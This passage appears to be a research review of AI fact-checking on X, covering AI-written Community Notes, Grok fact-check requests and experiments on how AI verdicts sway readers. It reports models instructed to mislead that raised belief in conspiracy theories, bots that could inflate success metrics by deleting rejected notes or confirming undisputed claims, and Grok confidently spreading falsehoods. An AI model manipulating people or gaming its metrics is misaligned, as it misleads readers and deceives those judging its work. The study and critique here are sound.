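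R Street prefers another measure, the "verdict success rate", which is the share of notes shown, out of all notes either shown or rated Not Helpful. The rate is 88.8 percent for AI notes and 68.5 percent for human notes. But it leaves out every undecided note, so it covers only 20 percent of the AI notes and 13 percent of the human ones.

R Street then uses it to project that 6,193 of the 7,040 AI notes left undecided only for lack of ratings would appear if people rated them. That seems far too high. R Street says the other 15,500 or so undecided AI notes were held back because a filter had found their support too one-sided. X had shown only 26 percent of the combined total of those notes and the notes that got a verdict. At that rate, about 1,800 of the 7,040 notes would appear. Li and Bakker found a similar rate, 27.9 percent, for notes with at least 30 ratings.

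Withdrawing weak notes can also raise an AI writer's verdict success rate without improving what it writes. Suppose a bot writes 100 notes, of which raters approve ten, reject five and leave the rest undecided. Its verdict success rate is 10 / 15, or 67 percent. If the bot had deleted four of the five rejected notes before they got a verdict, the rate would be 10 / 11, or 91 percent. The Community Writer does delete notes like this, so Miller and colleagues count both deleted and rejected notes as "low quality".

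One comparison covers only "stable" notes, meaning those that have a verdict, have been withdrawn or have reached a minimum number of ratings. The Community Writer had the highest success rate among these notes, though its lead over other AI writers was only just significant (p = 0.037).

Early deletion also saves volunteer raters time. The Community Writer's notes received only 22 percent of ratings but made up 52 percent of shown notes, so they needed about a quarter as many ratings per shown note as everyone else's. R Street had earlier put the figures at 304 ratings per shown AI note and 908 per human one. However, fewer people therefore examine the average AI note, which matters if ratings are the main protection against mistakes.

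The last difference is who the writers are. Indicator wrote in May that power over the programme had passed to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers", and R Street described the most productive AI writers as small operators, often individuals. But by June, X's own Community Notes team was producing more than half of all shown notes, and in October DiResta reported that X itself runs the six AI accounts that dominate the programme. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product and a co-author of the paper by Miller and colleagues, told Indicator that the growing number of shown AI notes proves people value them. However, the number grows partly because the Community Writer submits so many.

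### When people edit an AI's draft

In Collaborative Notes, people suggest changes to a draft by Grok. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* covers all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May 2026, on 10,600 posts.

About 40 percent of the suggestions disputed a claim, and 21 percent were about whether the post needed a note. Nearly half of all suggestions offered nothing anyone could check. Grok was most likely to act on criticism of sources (37.7 percent of such suggestions) and on editorial advice (31.3 percent). It acted on 1.2 percent of suggestions that expressed a value judgement. Another 4.8 percent of suggestions objected to using AI for notes at all, and these rarely changed the draft.

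Drafts generally scored higher after revision. In 285 revisions that adopted at least one suggestion, a challenge to the draft's main claim was associated with a 0.085 rise in the note's score, a useful amount when the threshold for showing a note is 0.40. Comments on whether a note was needed and suggestions about wording were associated with similar rises, and suggestions from people at either political extreme with slightly smaller ones.

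Some of this improvement may not be real. Grok revises a note more readily when raters have rejected it, and a score based on a few ratings is often low by chance. The next version would then tend to score higher even if the revision had changed nothing important. The lowest-scoring drafts improved most, which is consistent with this explanation. A fairer test would show some raters the old draft again and others the new one.

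Few collaborative notes ever appear, whether or not the revisions improve them. X showed 1.8 percent of them, compared with 14.1 percent of other AI notes and 9.0 percent of human notes from the same months. Counting posts instead of versions would raise the 1.8 percent to about 3 percent at most. A note needs about ten ratings to appear, but the median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions. Only 40.9 percent of people who rated a first version also rated the second. But 76.5 percent of the posts had no other note, so even a few published notes cover posts that nobody else had addressed.

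### What keeps people contributing

All of these systems rely on volunteers, and many volunteers leave. In October 2025, Indicator reported that 29 percent of people who began writing notes in the first half of 2023 were still active two years later. In 2024, the top 1 percent of authors wrote almost a third of all shown notes. The number of active authors had mostly been falling during 2025, so the decline began before AI writers wrote many notes.

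It is unclear whether AI writers make it worse. R Street found that people kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month through March 2026, and concluded that AI was adding to their work rather than replacing it. Miller and colleagues report that 86.0 percent more notes were shown per day in September 2026 than a year earlier. But if the Community Writer still accounted for 52 percent of those notes, all other writers, including other bots, produced about 11 percent fewer shown notes than a year earlier.

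Miller and colleagues view the overlap more favorably. On 42 percent of posts with a shown note, only AI writers had proposed one. They take this as a sign that people saw the AI note and were content with it, but people may equally have missed the post or decided that competing with a bot was pointless. When the Community Writer and another writer both propose notes on a post, the Community Writer is first 60 percent of the time. Humans still matter a great deal, since 30 percent of posts with a shown note had no AI proposal.

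There is even less evidence on what motivates volunteers. R Street argues that raters get only one real reward, the right to write notes, and that this means nothing to people who don't want to write. Among those who rated collaborative notes, 83.3 percent had already earned that right, so something else must motivate them. Miller and colleagues suspect it is the satisfaction of seeing a note appear. Of the ratings given to the Community Writer's notes, 29 percent go to notes that X ends up showing, compared with 17 percent for notes by the best human writers. They suggest that this higher rate could keep volunteers interested, but they do not measure whether it does.

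R Street proposes rewarding accurate raters with badges, better tools and perhaps free subscriptions. It acknowledges that material rewards invite cheating. If X measures accuracy by agreement with the final outcome, as its rules have before, even badges would give raters another reason to rate the way they expect others to.

### Accurate notes that readers never see

Success rates cover only posts that someone wrote a note on. NewsGuard found that 93.1 percent of false midterm claims had no visible note, which gives some idea of how many posts the rates leave out.

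Finding evidence is part of the difficulty. DiResta's election bot cannot access many official websites, and it would need paid access to read posts on X. DiResta complains that this means "paying to correct the lies that other people get paid to post". The bot runs on several models that check one another's work, but it still makes mistakes, so DiResta approves each note by hand.

Getting a good note approved is harder. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) examined a rumour that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update to the count. Screenshots of the Associated Press website, taken while it was updating its figures, had made the count look suspicious. The Associated Press and state officials disputed the allegations, and fact-checkers quickly explained what had happened. About fifty notes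 failed to correct the rumour. Some were by AI writers and others by people, so better research or neater wording would probably not have helped.

ISD, which studies extremism and disinformation, found the same pattern on a larger scale. About half of the notes on some 27,000 posts dealt with soft news such as culture and lifestyle, while accurate, well-sourced notes on political events often went unpublished. Professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) valued the programme's potential to cover more claims than they can, but criticised its uneven quality, risk of bias and slowness.

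ISD puts the median delay between a misleading post and a shown note at more than 15 hours, by which time most people who will see the post have seen it. AI writers can shorten the time before a note is written, but they have less effect on the wait for a verdict, because people still have to rate the note. In R Street's data, the median for that wait was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones.

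### Nobody has checked the shown notes

Li and Bakker, R Street, and Miller and colleagues all measured what raters thought of AI notes. None of them fact-checked a sample of the AI notes that were shown, and a rating of Helpful does not guarantee that a note is true.

People who mark a note down can tick "incorrect" as a reason, which is the closest the ratings come to measuring accuracy. Li and Bakker found it ticked on 24.0 percent of unfavourable or mixed ratings of AI notes and 22.6 percent of those of human notes. In R Street's figures for Not Helpful ratings, the shares were 31.9 percent for AI notes and 31.6 percent for human notes. So although the bots do better on tone and sourcing, there is no sign here that raters find them more accurate. But raters may tick "incorrect" on a true note they dislike, and they won't tick it on a false note they believe.

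Li and Bakker also compared the reliability of the sites that the bot and the human writers cited, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. The bot's sources averaged 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the human writers' sources averaged 3.21. These scores are weak evidence about accuracy, because the website covered only 58 percent of the bot's links and 38 percent of the human writers' links, and an article in a reliable newspaper may not support the sentence that cites it.

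R Street looked at some AI notes that raters had rejected and found that many were accurate but irrelevant. One correctly explained a meme character's origin under a post that was only making a joke. Another pointed out that a public figure was in Germany, when the post was about discussions at a conference there. These cases don't provide evidence about errors in the notes that raters approve.

*Beyond the Crowd* and the 2024 study of COVID-19 notes can't fill this gap, because they predate most AI notes. Researchers could fill it by drawing random samples of the AI and human notes that were shown, removing the labels, and having professionals check every claim against the cited source and the wider evidence. If 3 percent of human notes and 6 percent of AI notes were wrong, researchers would need about 750 of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. X shows that many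 AI notes in about a week. At the pace of June 2026, even a 3 percent error rate would mean roughly four wrong notes a day from the Community Writer alone.

A note can also do damage without raters approving it, as the AI draft about the Boston protest video did. Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard told Columbia Journalism Review that it was the first time she could remember a screenshot of a note spreading a false claim before the note had been fully rated. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, counted 1,143 notes by the account that wrote the draft between 1 September and mid-November, more than by any other contributor, human or AI. R Street's verdict success rate would exclude the draft if it never received enough ratings for a verdict.

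## Records of people asking chatbots to check posts

Requests to Grok and its replies are public, as notes and ratings are, so researchers can collect them in bulk. Renault, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) have the largest collection. They circulated their study in February 2026 as *@Grok Is This True?* and in September, with revised figures, as *Fact-checking using AI*. According to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), the September version counts 1,555,275 English-language requests between February and September 2025 to Grok and to Perplexity, an AI search engine whose bot also answers on X. The February version counted 1,671,841, which it put at 7.6 percent of everything users asked the two bots. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that by March 2026, tens of thousands of people a day were asking Grok to check something.

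People who ask Grok for a check are more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats. In the February version, supporters of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. Renault and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers and crowds have reached similar results. These counts can't show whether the bots are biased, because the posts checked from each side may differ in how often they are actually inaccurate (the base-rate trap).

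### What people ask and who sees the reply

In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied everything people ask Grok, not just fact-checking requests. They collected 169,137 requests and replies from Grok's first twelve weeks in public threads, March to May 2025, and used a language model to sort them by purpose. General questions, such as who appears in a picture, made up 36.6 percent. Another 17.8 percent asked Grok to verify something, 12.5 percent were part of a debate and 9.9 percent were jokes. The share of verification requests was more than twice what Renault and colleagues found, but their study covered more months and counted only requests in English.

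The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or answers. A wrong reply from Grok therefore usually misleads the person who asked and perhaps a few others in the thread. But a few replies spread widely, and even small audiences add up. Ten thousand replies with 44 views each would total 440,000 views.

Bobek and colleagues call the use of Grok "shallow" because 76.8 percent of the people in their data asked only once. That figure is probably too high, because they had only a sample of Grok's replies, and someone who asked every day could easily appear in it only once.

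### How often fact-checkers agree with Grok

For the September version, three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts that both bots had judged true, false or uncertain. Wack and Warren report that the verdicts of Grok 3, which then wrote the replies, matched a fact-checker's 57.9 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3 percent of the time. With 188 posts, that 1.4-point gap could easily be chance. In the February version, which used 100 posts, the figures were 54.5 and 64.0 percent, a statistically significant gap.

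A 57.9 percent match sounds like poor accuracy, but two judges can agree less often than either of them is right. Suppose each post has one correct label, the fact-checkers make their mistakes independently, and both wrong labels are equally likely. If each fact-checker is right with probability *p*, two of them agree when both are right or when both choose the same wrong label:

> agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)² / 2

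This comes to 0.593 when *p* is about 0.75. On the same assumptions, Grok would be right about 73 percent of the time. These figures are rough because some posts surely have no single correct label, and people with the same training may make the same mistakes.

The two bots also contradict each other. In the February version, they agreed on 52.6 percent of the posts both had rated, while on 13.6 percent one rated the post true and the other rated it false.

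Renault and colleagues also tested versions of Grok that developers can use outside X. These agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Most accuracy tests use models this way, so they may overstate how accurate Grok is when people tag it under a post. Mantzarlis thinks Grok may be right more often than wrong over many posts, but advises against trusting it on breaking news, where it has confidently spread falsehoods about the Bondi Beach attack, the killing of Alex Pretti and American strikes on Iran.

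### Half of the questioned posts may be true

Wack and Warren wanted to know how often people question accurate posts. They sampled a tenth of the replies that tagged Grok in January and February 2026 with phrases such as "is this true", a total of 47,899 requests. They dropped deleted posts, as well as posts that were themselves replies, because volunteers rarely write notes on replies. That left 29,294 posts. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to sort Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined.

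Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4 percent of them true. Of all posts with an answer, it judged 40.0 percent true, 37.9 percent false and 20.0 percent mixed, and declined to judge 2.1 percent. The share of true verdicts varied little by subject, from 49.4 percent for religion and identity to 58.3 percent for science and climate.

A bot that tended to agree with whatever it read would also produce many "true" verdicts. To check for this, Wack and Warren gave Perplexity 600 of the requests without Grok's answers. Where Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2 percent of Grok's true verdicts and 79.8 percent of its false ones. Counting requests instead of posts, Grok gave 469 true verdicts and 531 false ones per thousand. If Perplexity was always right, 395 of the true verdicts would be correct and 107 of the false ones would be wrong, which makes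 the corrected true share 50.2 percent.

So the estimate of about half relies on two language models, not just Grok, but Wack and Warren acknowledge that both may make the same errors. To determine how many of the posts were true, people would have to investigate a random sample of them. The set of 188 posts that Renault's fact-checkers rated comes closest to that.

People who ask for a check also don't always doubt the post. Some are curious, and some want Grok to embarrass the person they are arguing with. Claude classed 24.4 percent of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question. Leaving out requests that did not seem sincere raises the true share slightly, to 53.2 percent.

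Only 30.4 percent of Grok's answers named or linked to a source that people could use to check the verdict. Another 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8 percent gave no evidence. Community Notes is much stricter with AI writers and admits them only if they provide working links.

### Why a note cannot confirm a post

X showed a note on only 3.3 percent of the questioned posts, or about one for every thirty answers from Grok. It could not have shown a note confirming any of the posts. Volunteers who write a note must classify the post as either potentially misleading or not misleading, and X's code gives the status "Currently Rated Helpful" only to notes that call the post misleading. A confirming note therefore cannot appear on a post however highly raters score it, although the code can still reject it.

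Twitter stopped giving confirming notes any status in March 2022, saying that raters often marked them as unnecessary. It resumed later that year without the Helpful status, which X says it plans to allow eventually. The data seem to give little support to the original reason. In 2022, raters ticked "not needed" on 11.2 percent of their Not Helpful ratings of confirming notes, compared with 49.4 percent for notes that called a post misleading.

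Readers can mistakenly believe a false post or doubt a true one. A programme that only flags falsehoods can correct the first mistake but not the second. Wack and Warren cite a review of 67 articles which found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news. When genuine footage of the bombed school in Minab circulated during the 2026 war with Iran, a note on X could correct posts that placed it in Afghanistan, but X would not have shown a note confirming that the footage was real.

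Readers can infer almost nothing about a post's accuracy from the lack of a note. Volunteers may have found nothing wrong, nobody may have looked, or raters may have been unable to agree. Grok rated 51.4 percent of the posts it judged as true, and the share was only slightly higher, at 52.8 percent, among those without a shown note.

Professional fact-checkers also publish few confirmations. PolitiFact rated 11 percent of the claims it checked as true or mostly true, and Snopes 29 percent. Across 39 organisations, 8 percent of verdicts were "true". This is probably because newsrooms with little time pick claims that look false. By contrast, Wisconsin Watch, which gives yes-or-no answers to readers' questions, rated 73.7 percent of the claims it checked as true.

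Wack and Warren suggest that X test showing confirming notes that meet the same standard of evidence and agreement as other notes. Volunteers had already written 2,981 confirming notes on the questioned posts, and 60.6 percent of the ratings on these notes were Helpful, compared with 50.0 percent for notes calling a post misleading. But the idea is less promising than it sounds because of where volunteers write these notes.

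| Share of posts | Grok judged the post true | Grok judged the post false |
|---|---|---|
| Any note written | 10.4% | 25.7% |
| Note calling the post misleading | 10.0% | 25.4% |
| Note confirming the post | 5.0% | 6.6% |
| Note shown by X | 1.6% | 7.0% |

Only 0.4 percent of the posts that Grok judged true had a confirming note and no note calling them misleading. So about nine in ten of the confirmed posts in that column also had a proposed correction. Volunteers seem to write confirming notes mainly to argue against someone else's note, and seldom to reassure readers about a post nobody has tried to correct. Showing these notes would do little to help readers of the 89.6 percent of apparently true posts that have no note.

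Confirming notes were also slightly more common on posts that Grok judged false, and raters marked the notes on those posts Helpful slightly more often (62.2 percent of ratings against 58.6). Either Grok misjudged many of these posts or many of the confirming notes are wrong. The bridging formula might filter out the wrong notes. X would also have to decide whether confirming notes count toward an AI writer's hit rate. If they did, a bot could earn a large quota by confirming claims that hardly anyone disputes.

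Confirming a true post can still mislead readers if the post leaves something out. X had shown 171 Community Notes on posts that Grok judged true. Claude coded the notes, with no human check, and found that 57 percent called the main claim false, so either the note or Grok was wrong. Another 37 percent didn't dispute the main claim but objected to the framing, missing context, outdated information or a minor detail. In those cases, Grok and the note could both have been right.

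### Whether Grok drew volunteers away

Grok is much faster than the volunteers. In Wack and Warren's data, it usually answered within a minute, while the median note that was shown appeared 7.3 hours after the first person asked Grok about the post. Someone who wants to know whether a post is true therefore has little reason to request a note and wait.

Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou tried to measure how much Grok's launch had reduced participation in Community Notes. According to Indicator, they used data from the three months before the launch to project participation without Grok, then compared the projection with the three months after. Note requests, active contributors, new notes and ratings were all below the projection by statistically significant amounts. Renault and colleagues also saw a large drop in proposed notes. They speculate that chatbots replace notes more than they complement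 them, but say they have no evidence of cause.

A projection from three months of data is unreliable. If volunteers wrote 60,000, 65,000 and 70,000 notes in successive months, a straight line would predict 75,000 for the next, and a return to 65,000 would count as a loss of 10,000 even if Grok had no effect. The months before the launch were also unusual because they included a presidential inauguration and Meta's announcement that it would copy Community Notes, which may have brought in people who soon lost interest.

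The programme was also losing contributors. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that 930,000 people had written or rated at least one note by December 2024, but Indicator saw signs of fatigue among them. Wack and Warren's yearly totals show that new notes fell by 23 percent, from about 1.05 million in 2024 to 810,000 in 2025. Grok could have caused part of that decline, but annual figures can't separate its effect from that of fatigue or a quieter year after an election.

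After allowing for a post's popularity, subject and author, Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between how many times people had called on Grok about the post and whether anyone requested a note or X showed one. This is weak evidence against the idea that Grok displaces notes. However, every post in the analysis had at least one request to Grok, so there was no comparison with posts where nobody had asked. If a single answer satisfies most readers, further requests would make no difference.

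X now limits Grok's answers to paying subscribers at times of high demand, which may allow a better test of whether the chatbot takes work away from the volunteers. If non-subscribers request more notes during those hours than at similar times when Grok answers everyone, that would be much stronger evidence that it does.

### Whether people believe the answer

A log records what Grok told someone but not whether that person believed it. Most people don't reply afterwards, and those who do may be arguing for the benefit of others in the thread. Renault and colleagues therefore ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, which they describe in the February version. They showed participants fact-checks by language models, which made their beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies.

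Naming Grok as the source of a check led Republican and Democratic participants to respond differently, but naming Perplexity did not. Grok always answers under its own name on X, so the results for named checks are the better guide to how people respond there.

Even those results may not apply to the people in the logs. Participants in an experiment read the checks that researchers give them, whereas people on X choose whether to ask and which bot to ask. People who tag Grok probably trust it more than the average participant does, which would make its answers more persuasive to them, including the wrong ones. But those who tag it to win an argument may not intend to change their minds.

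## Experiments on what AI verdicts do to readers

Researchers test whether people believe AI verdicts by controlling who sees them and then comparing beliefs. In an early experiment, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half true and half false (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2024). They asked some people whether each headline was accurate and others whether they would share it. Some participants saw only the headlines. The rest saw ChatGPT 3.5's verdict under every headline, could click a button to reveal it, or saw a fact-check written by humans.

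The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false headlines that they believe. Someone who believes 12 of the 20 true headlines and 6 of the 20 false ones has a discernment of 60 − 30 = 30 points. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points for belief and 9 points for sharing. ChatGPT's verdicts did not raise it. Among people who saw all of ChatGPT's verdicts, discernment for belief was 4.5 points lower than among people who saw none, a gap that chance could explain.

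ChatGPT's handling of true headlines probably explains this. It labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false, but of the 20 true ones it labelled only three as true and four as false, and gave uncertain answers on the other 13. Belief in the four mislabelled headlines fell by 12.8 points. Belief in false headlines rose by 9.1 points when ChatGPT gave an uncertain answer, perhaps because its uncertain answers often described the event as possible. Only two false headlines got an uncertain answer, so the 9.1-point rise may depend on how those two answers were worded.

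The human fact-checks helped mainly by confirming true headlines, which raised belief in them by 15.6 points. They barely changed belief in false headlines. ChatGPT confirmed only three headlines, so it had little chance to produce the same gain. The researchers also didn't tell participants that people had written the human checks, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether readers prefer human checkers. It does support Wack and Warren's argument that correction systems neglect readers who doubt true posts.

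When people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdicts, about half opened nearly all of them and the rest opened only a few. People who opened the verdict on a false headline were 29 percentage points more likely to believe the headline, even when the verdict correctly called it false. They may have opened verdicts on headlines they already found believable, so this result doesn't show that correct verdicts backfire.

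ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date. It could not search the web, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that its accuracy on these headlines was 52 percent, counting unsure answers as wrong. Current checkers are far more accurate, but people may still follow wrong verdicts just as readily.

### Chatbots with a political slant

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested a newer model in live conversation. They built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1, both with web search. One used left-leaning news outlets and had instructions to express left-leaning principles, and the other used right-leaning outlets and had instructions to express right-leaning principles. Each began its answers with "true", "false" or "unverifiable", and had to cite a fact-checking site such as Snopes where possible.

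Participants rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with either a left-leaning or a right-leaning chatbot, and then rated it again. In the first experiment, 412 Americans used each chatbot for four headlines. In the second, 293 others saw examples of each chatbot's outlets and chose one chatbot for all eight headlines. Eighty-nine percent of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot, and 64 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The chatbots labelled between 80 and 91 percent of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot, the experiment and whether the headlines were true.

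The table gives the average change in trust, with the absolute value of Cliff's delta, a measure of effect size, in brackets. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random rating from after the conversation is higher than a random one from before it, minus the chance that it is lower.

| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 (0.47) | +1.09 (0.54) |
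| True, called false | −0.96 (0.37) | −1.02 (0.42) |
| False, called false | −0.78 (0.37) | −0.85 (0.41) |
| False, called true | +0.45 (0.19) | +0.27 (0.14) |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered trust in them about as much as a correct verdict raised it. Calling a false headline true had a weaker effect, possibly because participants already trusted false headlines less before consulting a chatbot. However, the chatbots' mistakes were not randomly distributed across headlines, and the true headlines they misjudged may have been unusually surprising, which would have made readers easier to sway.

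A verdict of "unverifiable" usually lowered trust in both true and false headlines, though not always by a statistically significant amount. ChatGPT 3.5's unsure answers raised trust in false headlines. Readers may take an explicit label as a warning and a phrase such as "it is possible that" as partial support, but none of these experiments compared the two wordings directly.

Political match between the chatbot and the participant mattered little. In the first experiment, trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the chatbot shared the participant's politics, with an effect size of about 0.1. The match mattered more when a true headline was politically distant from the participant, and a chatbot that seemed fairly close politically then raised trust more than one that seemed far away (0.27). For false headlines, the perceived match made no difference. Renault and colleagues found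 that responses split by party when participants knew a check came from Grok, so a famous name may divide readers more than an unfamiliar chatbot's slant does.

He, Horne and Nevo suggest three reasons why their chatbots helped readers when ChatGPT 3.5 had not: the chatbots could search the web, the headlines were recent, and participants could ask questions instead of reading a screenshot. The chatbots' accuracy seems most important to me, but much of it came from existing fact-checks, so readers might gain less from a chatbot that has to check a new rumour.

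### Talking people into and out of conspiracy theories

Those chatbots misled people by accident. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested models instructed to mislead. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. Another AI system fact-checked the theories and found about nine in ten false.

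| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o was about as good at raising belief in a theory as at lowering it, with or without its usual safeguards. Very large changes were more common when it argued against a theory. In the first experiment, 16 percent of participants moved at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for one. But people rated the model as more informative when it promoted a theory, and their trust in AI rose more afterward. High user ratings are therefore poor evidence that a chatbot's answers are accurate.

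Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success at promoting theories by about two thirds, while its debunking stayed about as effective. In 15 percent of the conversations, it did not promote the theory at all and often argued against it. In the others, it still raised belief somewhat, apparently by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, which a fact-checker that examines one sentence at a time would miss.

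Without such a reminder, only GPT-5.2 among the four newer models resisted the instruction to mislead. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6 complied and raised belief the most, even though a smaller share of its claims were false (41 percent) than of Grok 4's (82 percent) or Gemini 3 Pro's (89 percent).

After the conversations that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief ended 5.8 points lower than it started. That is encouraging, but people who get a wrong answer from a chatbot outside an experiment seldom get a personal correction minutes later.

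In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested AI debunking on people who held conspiracy beliefs about the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump or the September 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. All the conversations took place within 11 days of the event. The debunking conversations lowered belief by about 7 points more than conversations with the AI about an unrelated topic, and by about 6 points more than reading a list of the known facts.

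Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI relied less on evidence than it does with old conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution, asked people what would change their minds, and recommended credible sources. These are reasonable responses to an unproven claim, but the model also had instructions to lower belief, and the experiment can't show whether it would have talked people out of a suspicion that later proved correct.

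### Human, AI and joint labels

The named source of a verdict usually makes little difference to its effect. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) showed 2,049 American users of Facebook and Twitter a mix of true and false posts. Some participants saw warnings on the false posts, attributed to an AI tool, fact-checkers, other users or the platform. On a scale from −1 to 1, trust in the false posts fell by 0.14 with the AI warning, 0.12 with the fact-checker warning, 0.11 with the user warning and 0.10 with the platform warning. The differences between the four warnings were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

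Among people who distrusted news organisations, however, the AI warning had more than twice the effect of the fact-checkers' warning (0.47 against 0.21 standard deviations). Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, found a similar pattern among Republicans who used a simulated social media feed. AI labels reliably reduced reactions, comments and reposts on false posts, while labels from independent fact-checkers did not. The effects were small. Across all sources, a label lowered engagement by 1.8 percentage points from a baseline of 57.5 percent.

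The Psychologist describes research in which labels from human fact-checkers reduced belief in false headlines by 12.9 percent even among people with no trust in fact-checkers. Attitudes to AI may be changing. Hegemann cites a 2020 study in which AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information.

People's stated preferences are a poor guide to what influences them. In an experiment with 480 people, Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, found that participants thought less of AI fact-checks than of human ones, but that a joint human and AI label raised their opinion of a check's quality. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) preferred comments by humans, followed by comments by humans with AI help, then comments by AI alone. Yet *More Than Just Warnings* (2025), an experiment with 537 people, found that the source of a credibility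 label had minimal effect on opinions.

People's trust in AI checkers seems to come partly from their beliefs about machines in general. In a study of 291 Americans, *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that trust depended on how strongly the checker evoked positive assumptions about machines. Such assumptions are not evidence that a particular checker is accurate or inaccurate. A joint human-AI label can mislead in the same way if it reassures readers when a person has only glanced at the AI's work.

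### Following a verdict or checking it

Readers often follow wrong verdicts, whatever the source. *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong* (Horne and Nevo, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,313 people in which some of the warning labels on news headlines were wrong. Participants relied on the wrong labels anyway. Horne and Nevo argue that this habit is sensible as long as most labels are correct, because few people have time to investigate every headline.

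People can judge AI verdicts better when the evidence is in front of them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people AI verdicts on eight claims. Half the verdicts were wrong, and each came with two evidence documents that opened on the same screen. Participants accepted 73 percent of the correct verdicts and 36 percent of the wrong ones. Nearly two thirds of them opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10 to 28 percent of people clicked on links to outside sources.

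Warren and colleagues made checking unusually easy by putting the evidence one click away and allowing up to five minutes per claim. They also gave participants a reason to check by asking them to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Even so, participants accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts, which is a high rate under these conditions. Participants who trusted the AI more, and so were more likely to accept its mistakes, also relied less on the evidence.

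A written explanation can discourage checking. In the same experiment, 83 percent of people without a real explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those who had one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), passages from the source lowered reliance on the AI, while AI explanations that recommended a decision led people to miss errors. An AI checker should therefore show the relevant passage beside its verdict so that readers can compare the two.

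### A checker that is right nine times in ten

If readers mostly follow verdicts, the effect on their beliefs depends on how many verdicts are wrong and which claims the errors fall on. Suppose a checker is right about 90 of 100 claims. Each "true" verdict raises belief by 10 points and each "false" verdict lowers it by 10. If the checker is right about a share *t* of the true claims, average belief in them changes by

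> 10*t* − 10(1 − *t*) = 10(2*t* − 1)

With *t* = 0.9, belief in true claims rises by 8 points. The same formula gives the fall in belief in false claims if *t* is replaced by the share of false claims the AI gets right. The gap between belief in true and false claims widens by the sum of the rise and the fall.

| Claims | Errors on true / false claims | Belief in true claims | Belief in false claims | Widening of the gap |
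|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 true, 50 false | 5 / 5 | +8.0 | −8.0 | 16.0 |
| 50 true, 50 false | 9 / 1 | +6.4 | −9.6 | 16.0 |
| 20 true, 80 false | 2 / 8 | +8.0 | −8.0 | 16.0 |
| 20 true, 80 false | 9 / 1 | +1.0 | −9.8 | 10.8 |

With equal numbers of true and false claims, moving errors onto the true ones doesn't change the gap, but it lowers readers' average belief across all 100 claims by 1.6 points. When only 20 claims are true, nine errors affect almost half of them. Readers then gain almost no confidence in true claims, even though the checker is still right 90 percent of the time.

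In experiments by He, Horne and Nevo, AI errors changed readers' trust more when the headline was true than when it was false. In the first experiment, trust in true headlines rose by 0.93 points after a correct verdict and fell by 0.96 after a wrong one, a difference of 1.89. Trust in false headlines fell by 0.78 after a correct verdict and rose by 0.45 after a wrong one, a difference of 1.23. The effect of an error was therefore about one and a half times as large for true headlines, and in the second experiment it was nearly twice as large.

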